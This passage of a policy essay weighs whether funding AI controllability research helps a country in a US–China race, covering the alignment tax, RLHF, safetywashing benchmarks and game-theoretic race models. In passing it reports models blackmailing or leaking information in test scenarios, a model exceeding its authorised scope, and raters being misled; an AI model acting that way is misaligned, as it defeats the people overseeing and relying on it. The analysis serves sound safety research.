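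Joint testing would require more trust. The American and British AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model together in 2024, and an international network of such institutes has run a pilot exercise using software from two of its members. But the United States and Britain are allies. American and Chinese institutions could begin by running the same published tests on their own models and comparing the results. The Chinese participants might include CnAISDA, the network that China presents as its counterpart to the institutes. Each side would have to trust the other's figures, which is another reason to fund verification.

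An international institute would be the most ambitious option. Bucknall and colleagues discuss a shared computing cluster for safety research that needs very large models, and compare it to the physics laboratory CERN and the International Space Station. Researchers could also use its computers to test verification methods. But they note that ITER, a fusion energy project in which rival powers share the costs, is nine years behind schedule.

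US policy would be another obstacle. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A shared cluster with Chinese users would probably need an exemption. Building on joint reviews of the evidence would be much easier. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, contributed to one such review in 2024, the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI.

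Even an open programme would need to keep some results secret. The obvious candidates are tests involving biological weapons or cyberattacks and the specific security measures that protect a company's model weights. Bucknall and colleagues think countries could still agree on general standards for protecting weights, as they have for encryption, while each keeps its own systems private.

The hardest cases would be projects whose military or commercial value became clear only at the end. Research on detecting deception, for example, might produce a much better way of training models. A funding agency could assess every proposal against the four risks before awarding a grant, make publication the default, and ask researchers to report unexpected results of this kind before releasing them. The review would cause delays and deter some academics, so the agency would need to limit it to a few projects.

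### What the US–China dialogue covers

China and the United States held AI talks in September 2026 during trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the talks as candid and constructive. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led them, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper. Later that month, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange to follow in November. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), while China calls it the China–US AI Dialogue.

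Neither part of the agreement provides for joint research or money. The incident channel would be most useful in a case like LaRoche's, where one government needs to explain quickly that it has lost control of a system and isn't attacking. But the investor Stephen Wu told the AFP news agency that the channel's value depends on what counts as an incident and who is at each end.

The plans for November went a little further. Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* also reports that he said neither country should have illusions about their differences. The risk of the exchange on testing would depend on how detailed it was. Agreeing on when developers should test a model would be a protocol, the safest of Bucknall's four areas, but explaining how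 to test for dangerous abilities would be an evaluation method.

The Chinese side seems to have wanted clearer rules. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article from a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested that the two countries first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what would happen if either country failed to report. The article pointed out that without reports, there would be no record of cases for studying how the risks develop. Such records would help controllability researchers in both countries, even if the governments never shared a control method.

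On 24 November, Gilad Abiri, who had criticised the "Regulation Sacrifice", proposed in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the dialogue instead turn next to what developers must do before they release a system.

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Chinese state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent said the next day the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks includes this agreement. The agreement resembles the understanding on nuclear weapons that Joe Biden reached with Xi in November 2024, but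 it covers far more decisions and does not define them.

Bessent added that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview defended chip restrictions and the need for an American lead. Governments can evidently see themselves as competitors and still agree that they both benefit from human control. But a promise to keep people involved doesn't require either side to reveal anything, so it is weak evidence about whether they would share research.

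The dialogue's November round was separate from the leaders' meeting. United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed the round for 27 November and were preparing it through their trade talks, but whether it took place as planned remains unconfirmed.

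## Whether controllability research helps or slows the country that pays for it

People who want to win the race through controllability research expect it to make their country's AI more useful, while Trump and Sacks expect safety demands to shorten the American lead. The two sides disagree about the alignment tax, which is the performance, time or money that a developer gives up to make a system controllable. A positive tax slows any country that does control work, but if the tax is negative, the work improves the product by more than the developer gives up, which helps that country and perhaps its rivals too.

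*SAVeR²* (2026), a paper on training models that reason step by step, defines one part of the tax exactly. If J₀ is a model's score on reasoning tests before safety training and J₁ is its score afterwards, the tax is J₀ − J₁, or zero if the score has not fallen. An improved score therefore doesn't count as a negative tax. The definition also leaves out money and delay, and someone worried about a lead of six to nine months would want to know how many weeks the work takes.

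### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The standard example of a negative tax is RLHF, the training method behind ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, explain how OpenAI applied it to GPT-3, an early large language model:

1. People wrote good answers to sample prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts to imitate them.
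2. For about 33,000 prompts, people ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. A separate reward model learned to give each answer a score that predicted the rankings. If one answer scores a point more than another, the reward model expects people to prefer it about 73 per cent of the time.
3. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts, and training pushed it towards answers that the reward model scored highly. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the model that came out of step 1.

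OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for this work and called the resulting models InstructGPT. It tested them on prompts from customers whose data it had not used in training. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3 85 per cent of the time, give or take 3 points. When OpenAI gave GPT-3 a prompt with examples to help it follow instructions, they still preferred InstructGPT's answers 71 per cent of the time, give or take 4 points. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of the parameters to the full-sized GPT-3.

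The *Wall Street Journal*'s figure of "more than 70%" in support of alignment is consistent with the 71 per cent result, but it is unconfirmed whether the figure came from this study.

InstructGPT also took little extra computing power to train. For the largest model, steps 1 and 3 used about 1.8 per cent as much as GPT-3's original training. RLHF made the model worse on some academic tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues removed most of this loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into step 3, though the model still lagged behind GPT-3 on two reading tests and on translation. InstructGPT was therefore better than GPT-3 at the tasks OpenAI's customers cared about and slightly worse at a few others.

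But a rater's preference is only partial evidence of control. It shows that the model gave the answer a person wanted, which is part of doing what operators intend. InstructGPT also made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text. The raters did not test whether the model would stay within authorised limits or accept shutdown. They saw only its answers, so they could have been misled like the people who watched the robotic arm appear to grasp an object. The model also complied with most harmful requests, and it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 when researchers asked for it.

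RLHF also relies on raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* quotes OpenAI researchers Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who warned in 2023 that RLHF would not scale to systems much smarter than the people supervising them. RLHF's negative alignment tax is therefore weak evidence about the tax of whatever method replaces it.

### Is the tax really negative?

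*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the best outcome would be a control method so useful that no competitor could do without it. Its early example is RLHF, which all the leading laboratories use, including some that seem to care little about alignment. It also cites Anthropic's 2022 finding that its alignment training improved large models but made those with fewer than about 10 billion parameters less capable.

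One commenter replied that RLHF raters reward answers for helpfulness and for harmlessness. If they rewarded only helpfulness, the model might become even more capable, which would mean that harmlessness training reduces capability and the gain from helpfulness training hides the loss. InstructGPT fits this explanation, because OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness first during training. Its success therefore shows the benefit of teaching a model to follow instructions, but not of teaching it to refuse some of them.

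Another commenter pointed out that a firm should compare control work with other uses of the same money. Suppose that $10 million of alignment research adds $12 million to a firm's revenue, while $10 million of capability research would add $15 million. The alignment research is profitable, but the firm makes $3 million less than it would have from capability research. This is the comparison that matters in a race, since a rival could be spending its money on capability.

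Research on reasoning models has found a safety tax, meaning that safety training reduces their capability. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that training models to reason at length had made them more likely to give harmful answers. Further safety training made them safer but lowered their accuracy on three reasoning tests. Others have since tried to reduce the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that one group kept the parameters most important for reasoning fixed during safety training, and another found that shorter examples of safe reasoning gave a better trade-off. *SAVeR²* proposes choosing examples of moderate difficulty and rewarding the model on several measures that a program can check.

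The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that studies of the tax measure different things, and that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that more of one must mean less of the other. The size of the tax evidently depends on the method, and research can lower it, so even someone concerned mainly with speed has a reason to fund the search for methods with a smaller tax.

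### Do more capable models become safer anyway?

If scaling up models also made them controllable, firms would solve the problem while making better products. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested that premise on the benchmarks researchers then used to measure safety. Dan Hendrycks, a co-author, later helped write "Superintelligence Strategy".

Researchers combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, which accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation between models. They then checked whether each safety benchmark ranked the models in the same order as the capability score. A correlation of 1 means the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and 0 means no relation. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

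| Benchmark | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising stronger models) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Holds conversations of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts that people wrote to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
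| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids unethical behaviour in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| Biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. The capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so MT-Bench was at least as good a measure of capability as a typical capability test. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present such capability gains as progress on safety. They recommend that safety researchers work on problems that will persist or get worse as models grow.

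The same reasoning applies to public money. If a safety property improves whenever a firm trains a better model, a grant for it would mostly fund work the firm would do anyway. A problem like sycophancy, which was worse in more capable models, is a better candidate for public funding.

These correlations are limited evidence about the alignment tax because they compare different models, rather than the same model before and after control work. Developers of the most capable models may also do more safety training, so capability need not be the cause of a high score. The study also left out transparency, anomaly detection and hidden triggers for bad behaviour, because those areas lacked established benchmarks. These are among the subjects an army buying AI would most want studied.

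Safetywashing also weakens Rosenblatt's evidence that control research improves performance. *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* (Rosenblatt, 2025) lists ten papers in which "alignment" techniques improved performance, but at least four of them mainly report better results in mathematics, common-sense questions or planning. In one, a model learned to criticise wrong solutions instead of imitating right ones, and reached a high standard in mathematics after about an hour of training. The result is useful, but anyone trying to build a better model would have wanted it. If every technique that makes answers more accurate counts as alignment, the alignment tax will be negative by definition. In a more relevant paper on the list, averaging a model's parameters from before and after RLHF preserved more of its abilities for a given amount of alignment than more complicated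 methods did.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) asked a similar question about AI agents in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One of their tests, R-Judge, measures how well a model can judge whether records of an agent's actions are safe. Its correlation with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.71 when they gave equal weight to recognising safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 when they counted safe records alone. In a separate test with fictional scenarios, models with higher knowledge scores were somewhat more likely to blackmail someone or leak information (the correlation between knowledge and good behaviour was −0.44).

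These samples are small, and small samples can mislead. Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between two safety scores across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but it disappeared when they had 18 models. The figures in "Safetywashing" come from only 26 models and could also change with a different selection.

In other recent tests, too, greater capability gave little assurance of safety. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures models' inclination towards unsafe behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher on capability than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, but slightly lower on avoiding harm. That benchmark concerns human rights, so it is only indirect evidence about control. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in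 AI agents, reports that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability much more than greater capability alone would have. Control research can therefore achieve something that scaling doesn't, which it must do to be worth public money.

### Could safety measures cost the United States its lead?

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that safety measures would slow the United States too little to matter. He mainly discusses regulation, such as laws requiring large developers to publish safety policies and test whether their models could help with attacks on infrastructure.

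He estimates the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that already run such tests, at $5 million and $15 million, and allows $25 million for OpenAI to do the same work. He guessed that training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add at most a thousandth to the cost. People at AI laboratories told him that complexity, staff and delay would raise that to about 1 per cent. He adds another 1 per cent for outside audits and devices that report the location of chips, which he expects safety advocates to ask for next. If America can train a model 10 times as large as China's best without these measures, it can train one about 9.8 times as large with them.

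His figures also imply a delay. He equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. If equal ratios of computing power correspond to equal amounts of time, an extra cost of c (0.02 for 2 per cent) shortens that lead by a fraction log(1 + c) / log(10). For 2 per cent, that is about 0.9 per cent of the lead, or three to six days.

Alexander's estimate of 1 per cent for audits and chip tracking may be wrong, since he says he doesn't know the details, and redesigning how chips report their location could be expensive. He concedes that ten measures costing 10 per cent each might together tip a close race. By the same formula, they would reduce a tenfold advantage to a little under fourfold, a loss of five to ten months.

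Delay is a more serious problem. A law that makes a developer wait a month for test results may cost very little, but it uses up a seventh of a seven-month lead. Alexander includes delay in his 1 per cent, but expressing it as a share of training costs hides how much it would matter in a close race. A limit on computing power for training would also cost far more than 1 per cent, and the cost would rise as firms bought more chips.

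Alexander's comparison with chip exports is harder to dismiss. Citing the Institute for Progress, he writes that selling advanced chips to China could cut the American advantage in computing power from 10–30 times to about twice. Someone who opposes a 1 per cent testing cost to protect the lead should be far more alarmed by those sales, yet David Sacks has opposed the testing and questioned the export controls. Alexander also thinks safety measures might lengthen the lead, because rules on protecting model weights would make them harder for China to steal and tracking chips would make smuggling harder.

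Funding research need not impose any of these costs. If no law forces developers to adopt an expensive result, Alexander's estimate is best read as an upper limit on how much a modest research programme could reduce the lead.

Alexander expects China's best chance to be in applications, such as putting AI into factories and drones, and thinks safety rules hardly affect these. Controllability research might affect them more. If CNAS is right that trust will limit what customers can use AI for, better control would help America most in applications, where Alexander thinks the country is weakest.

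### What poor control costs

Developers also lose time when they can't control a model. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A method that fixed this fault before October would have let OpenAI sell the model sooner, so the method's tax, measured in time, would have been negative.

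But the fault delayed the release because OpenAI tested for it and acted on the result. A developer that skipped the test could have released the model on time and faced consequences only if something went wrong later. How much poor control hurts a developer commercially therefore depends on who checks for it, whether the developer, its customers or a government. If a country's laboratories test carefully and its rival's don't, only the careful country loses time at first, and better control methods are worth more to it than to its rival.

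The cancelled release is less useful as an argument for public funding. OpenAI bore the cost of the delay, so it already has a strong reason to pay for the solution.

### Can a country keep the benefit?

A country that develops a control method keeps the improvement in its own AI after a rival copies the method. Suppose a method is worth $1 billion a month to American users, and worth the same to Chinese users once their developers copy it four months later. Americans keep gaining $1 billion a month, but their advantage over China from the method stops growing at $4 billion. A government that wants better AI should count the whole benefit, while one that only wants to beat China should count only the $4 billion.

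How long a country can keep a method to itself depends on what a rival needs to copy it. InstructGPT was easy to copy because Ouyang and colleagues published the steps, the amounts of data and the formula for training the reward model. A competitor still needed prompts and people to rank the answers, but InstructGPT used only 40 contractors, and hiring that many is not very hard. Competitors can probably also reproduce some of the resulting behaviour through distillation. Alexander observes that most advances in either country quickly reach the other, through ordinary diffusion or theft.

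Secrecy could slow the spread of a controllability method, but it would also keep the method from university researchers and outside evaluators who might find its faults. Secrecy would work best for methods that depend on unusual data or on know-how that is hard to write down. Even then, American firms would have to keep these methods from one another or trust one another's security.

Some of what public money buys spreads less easily to other countries. CNAS's proposals included trained staff in federal agencies and realistic copies of national security systems for testing models. China could read about these test systems, but it would have to build its own. A country can also gain more from a published method by adopting it faster. If American agencies took six months to adopt a control method and Chinese agencies took two years, the United States would have the advantage for 18 months,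 even if the paper was free to everyone.

Controllability research looks like a poor way to get ahead in a race if only relative position matters. Rivals have every reason to copy a method with a negative tax, meaning one that improves performance, so it won't give the country that invented it much of a lead. They have little reason to copy a method with a positive tax, which reduces performance, so a country that adopts one alone falls slightly behind. This argument leaves out accidents, however, and a method that reduces performance by 2 per cent could easily be worth having if it prevented a shutdown of the power grid.

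### Which research needs public money?

Firms will pay for control work when customers notice the results, as they did with RLHF. They also fund some work less directly tied to their products. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of whether AI agents could carry out training that reduces deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Anthropic chose these problems partly because many have public benchmarks, which let researchers measure success. It contrasted them with supervising a model on tasks that people can't judge, where progress is much harder to measure.

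If AI agents make the measurable work cheap, firms will need even less help with it. Public money would then be more useful for creating tests where none exist, and for problems whose solution nobody can sell. For example, a firm that found no sleeper agents in its model could advertise the fact, but customers could not tell a thorough search from a careless one. A fix for sycophancy may also be hard to sell, since some customers like to hear that they are right.

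Researchers disagree about how much controllability work remains. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough to keep AI under control. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even without further progress on alignment. If they are right, commercial research may already cover most of what is needed. Transformer argues that some of the largest problems are still unsolved. Since nobody has yet had to control a system much more capable than its supervisors, a government can't safely assume that the optimists are right.

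Rosenblatt proposes that data centres on federal land set aside part of their computing power for "capability-friendly" alignment research. That would please developers, but it would direct public resources towards the projects firms are most willing to fund themselves. His comparison with precision-guided weapons supports a better policy, which is to fund control methods that firms reject because they are too expensive or reduce performance too much. Military research made expensive early guidance systems cheap, and public funding could similarly reduce the drawbacks of these methods.

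A funding agency could ask applicants why no company would pay for their project, and whether the problem has shrunk as models have become more capable. The answers wouldn't be enough to justify a grant, because a project that no company would pay for can still be useless. As Ren and colleagues note, a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good. The agency would still need experts to judge whether the work could succeed.

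## Whether more controllability research makes a race safer

Public money can pay for control methods that firms would not develop themselves, but developers still decide how to use them. A developer that gets a cheaper way to make AI safe might build a safer system, or it might build a more powerful one and accept the same risk as before. Economists and political scientists have used mathematical models of races to work out when each outcome is likely.

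### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

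A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the rival. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − D.

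1. Overtaking is worth about s − D to the follower, since that is its chance of a safe win.
2. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), since the leader's AI is safe with probability s.
3. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s − D is no more than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses a safety level of s = D/e, or 1 if D/e exceeds 1. With a lead of D = 0.2 and hostility of e = 0.5, s is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If e rises to 1, s falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. A larger lead makes the leader safer, as Amodei would expect, but greater hostility can cancel the benefit.

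### Cheaper safety and greater hostility

Armstrong and colleagues don't include research that reduces how much safety slows a team down, so the following extension is not theirs. Let k be the speed a team loses per unit of safety, so that its score is c − ks. The same three steps then give s = D/(ke). The original model has k = 1.

A method that halved k would double the leader's safety level, s, from 0.4 to 0.8 in the example with e = 0.5. But if advocates had obtained the money for it by persuading each country that the other's victory would be a catastrophe, and this had doubled e to 1, s would be back at 0.4 and the race would be no safer than before.

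The result depends on the product of k and e. If research cut k by 10 per cent, the race would still become safer if race language raised e by 5 per cent, but not by 12 per cent. Nobody has measured either effect. One grant application probably has no effect on e, while a national campaign lasting years might raise it a lot. Race language could raise e even when both countries are already racing, so the argument doesn't depend on the language having started the race.

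If control work improves the product (a negative alignment tax), k is zero or negative and the leader can choose complete safety without losing speed. This would solve the problem in this model, whatever the value of e.

It also matters who has the cheaper method. With D = 0.2 and e = 0.5, halving k for one team or both gives these results:

| Who has the cheaper method | Leader's safety level |
|---|---|
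| Neither team | 0.4 |
| The follower only | 0.27 |
| Both teams | 0.8 |
| The leader only | 1 |

The main reason to share control methods with China is that real AI agents can do damage abroad whether or not their developer is ahead. In the race model, only the winner can cause a disaster, so nobody gains when the follower's systems become safer. The model seems to support withholding the methods, because a follower with a more efficient one can overtake at less risk to itself, and the leader then has to cut its own precautions to stay ahead.

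Several other assumptions carry the result:

- The first team to finish takes the whole prize, and nobody can catch up later.
- Both teams know exactly how far apart they are and how much risk each precaution removes.
- Neither team would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory.
- Each team's capability is fixed, so a team with cheaper safety can't respond by building something more dangerous.

The last assumption is especially favourable to controllability research, and later models drop it.

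### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also examine races in which teams know less about one another. They draw each team's capability at random from between 0 and μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ = 2 and e = 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
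| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, for instance, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

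More information is also usually harmful, because teams that discover they are close together take fewer precautions. The race is always safest when no team knows anyone's capability. But if both μ and e are low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

These findings suggest that publishing research that tests what models can do could make a race more dangerous, because rivals could learn that they are close. However, Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement. They suggest reducing enmity by sharing discoveries or merging projects, and favouring technical approaches in which cutting corners brings little advantage. Research that lowers k would have the same effect as favouring those approaches, since halving k is equivalent to doubling μ.

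### When safer technology encourages riskier choices

GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* asks readers to imagine that researchers find a cheap way to align many, but not all, AI systems and tell every company and government about it. It then asks whether this would always make AI systems safer.

More controllability research might not make a race safer, according to Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft about races between two states. In their model, each state has one of three levels of knowledge about a technology and may move up a level each period. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, once it reaches the second level, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. The technology is perfectly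 safe at the third level, but a state that waits to reach it might lose the race first. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race reduces the loser's payoff by e, which is less than 1.

Their first proposition applies when both states are at the second level, and it has two conditions. The weaker version's chance of having no effect, either good or bad, must lie in an intermediate range, and its chance of causing a disaster must be low enough. There is then a threshold for the risk of the powerful version:

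- At or above the threshold, the states can settle on the weaker version, and the overall risk stays constant however dangerous the powerful one is.
- Below it, they deploy the powerful version, and the overall risk falls as that version becomes safer.
- The overall risk is higher just below the threshold than it is above.

A safety improvement that lowers the powerful version's risk to just below the threshold therefore makes the race more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. Their calculations suggest that it also happens when one state is ahead.

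Solving the model for two level states, with the values that Stafford and colleagues use in their illustrations, gives these overall risks of disaster:

| Risk each time a state deploys the powerful version | Overall risk with low enmity (e = 0.3) | Overall risk with high enmity (e = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9% | 26% |
| 20% | 21% | 21% |
| 6% | 6% | 6% |

With low enmity, making the powerful version slightly safer more than doubles the overall risk, because both states start to use it. With high enmity, both states already use it, so the same improvement lowers the risk. A large enough improvement makes the race safer in both cases.

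Higher enmity never makes the race safer in this model, but it makes safety research less likely to backfire. This is a poor defence of race language, because hostility has that effect only by first making both states reckless.

Stafford and colleagues give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which major armed forces have avoided using for fear of terrible mistakes. Partial improvements in safety might persuade governments to deploy them while substantial risks remain. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is similar, since a partial fix could have led the company to release a more capable model that still had some of its faults. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share results until they have reduced the risk substantially, or work on making less powerful versions safer.

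The risk jumps suddenly partly because the model has only two versions to choose between at the second level. With many versions and many developers, the change would probably be more gradual. But a funding agency can still use the condition for backfiring by asking whether developers are currently holding something back for safety reasons. If they are, the agency should worry that a small improvement in controllability could backfire. If they are already deploying the riskiest systems they can build, almost any improvement helps.

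### Rivals who fall behind

A second proposition in the same draft bears on whether a large lead is safe. It applies if the weaker version's risk is low enough when a state understands it well, the powerful version's risk is intermediate, and knowledge grows either slowly enough or quickly enough. Let q be the chance that deploying the weaker version either wins the race or causes a disaster. If e × q exceeds a threshold, a race with a leader and a laggard is more dangerous than a level one. If e × q is below that threshold but more than twice the weaker version's risk, the level race is more dangerous. If e × q is less than twice that risk, both states wait until the technology is safe.

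A state that is behind, hates losing and has a decent chance of winning with its existing systems will take safety risks. If it catches up, it can achieve the same performance more safely, so it becomes more careful. A state too far behind to have much chance will wait. A US lead might therefore make China more cautious if hostility were moderate and less cautious if it were severe. Control methods that helped China deploy its existing systems safely would be most valuable if hostility were severe.

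One behavioural experiment suggests that competition can make people careless even when they don't underestimate the danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were losing were more likely to choose unsafe development, and they also responded to what their opponents had done earlier. Their attitudes to risk alone did not explain their choices. The participants were individuals playing a simplified game, so governments may behave differently.

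### How much of the gain would racing undo?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a more detailed estimate. It models three AI companies, rather than two states, during a period when AI systems help to build their successors. Each company decides how much of its computing power to use for capability research. In the basic scenario, the companies use half, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent.

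If safety research became 25 per cent more productive and the companies kept to the same pace, the risk would fall to 63 per cent. But they would respond by raising capability research to 61 per cent of their computing power, so the risk would fall only to 66 per cent. This response would cancel about a quarter of the reduction in risk, and up to about a third for the larger improvements that Gan considers.

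On these figures, controllability research makes the race safer even though companies partly offset it. However, the 75 per cent is the judgement of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and Gan uses it as an illustration. The model also fixes safety research at 5 per cent of computing power, so companies can't respond to better methods by reducing that share. Real companies might, which would increase the offset.

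In Gan's model, better research also achieves much less than slowing down together. If a single rule held all three companies to the pace that was best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and have a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe. Requiring each company to devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety, without limiting its pace, would leave the risk at about 54 per cent. The White House accord doesn't slow the race in this model, because each company still has as much to gain from speeding up.

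Public support can take the form of computing power as well as research grants, and then the conditions are different. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model competitors who buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. Three numbers determine the result:

- α is how strongly safety responds to computing power spent on it.
- β is how strongly performance responds to computing power spent on it.
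- θ is how much harder safety becomes as performance improves.

When the competitors are identical, cheaper computing power makes a safe outcome less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold is 1. Doubling the computing power spent on both safety and performance would then multiply each competitor's odds of avoiding a disaster by about 0.7 if θ is 2, and by about 1.2 if θ is 0.5. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by solving the model for many combinations of values, rather than proving them.

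This condition concerns computing power that developers can use for anything, so it doesn't imply that a safety method requiring fewer resources would backfire. It does matter for Rosenblatt's proposed data centres on federal land. If safety gets hard quickly as models improve, the harm from computing power used there for other work could outweigh the benefit from the part reserved for alignment.

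Jensen and colleagues also find that a large enough subsidy to one competitor can make disaster very unlikely, provided that the competitors would lose a lot in a disaster. The others become practically unable to compete, and the favoured one can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy can reduce safety by pushing the others to cut corners. Subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often reduces safety too.

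In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this raises or lowers risk depends on whether the number of firms exceeds a critical level. With few firms, the extra resources may improve safety because developers have room to pursue both speed and safety, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Above the critical level, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

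### What happened in strategy games

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments, such as those of the United States and China, and companies, such as Google and Baidu, that all want to develop radically transformative AI. The paper covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total. An independent specialist questioned the three senior facilitators in a structured way about what they had seen.

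The facilitators recalled companies that emphasised safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Theft of models or the methods behind them was among the most common events in the games. Several teams often reached transformative AI at the same time, and when one side seemed about to win, the losing side often used military force to stop the other from deploying its system.

Good outcomes almost always required coordination between players who had strong reasons to compete. Cooperation usually happened only when governments imposed it, and deception was common even after players had agreed to slow down and focus on safety. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that coordinating safety research could be critical, though they did not expect every company and country to contribute equally. They also became more willing to accept China "winning" if an agreement protected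 the autonomy of Western states.

The games fit the models in some ways, but they are weak evidence that the models are right. The designers built the game to resemble a race and to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so it isn't surprising that players raced. The findings also depend on the judgement of three people who ran the games and helped write the paper. Testing the effect of controllability research would require comparing otherwise similar games with more and less of it.

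Players in the games could steal the leader's AI model or attack, options that the simplest models leave out. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, for example, the follower can only cut its own precautions or accept defeat. Better control methods wouldn't remove the danger of theft or attack.

### Pledges and pauses in 2026

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it revised this policy, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues' formula predicts, in which the leader takes fewer precautions when its lead is small. Better control methods could make the weaker pledge matter less, because a company with adequate safeguards doesn't have to decide whether to pause.

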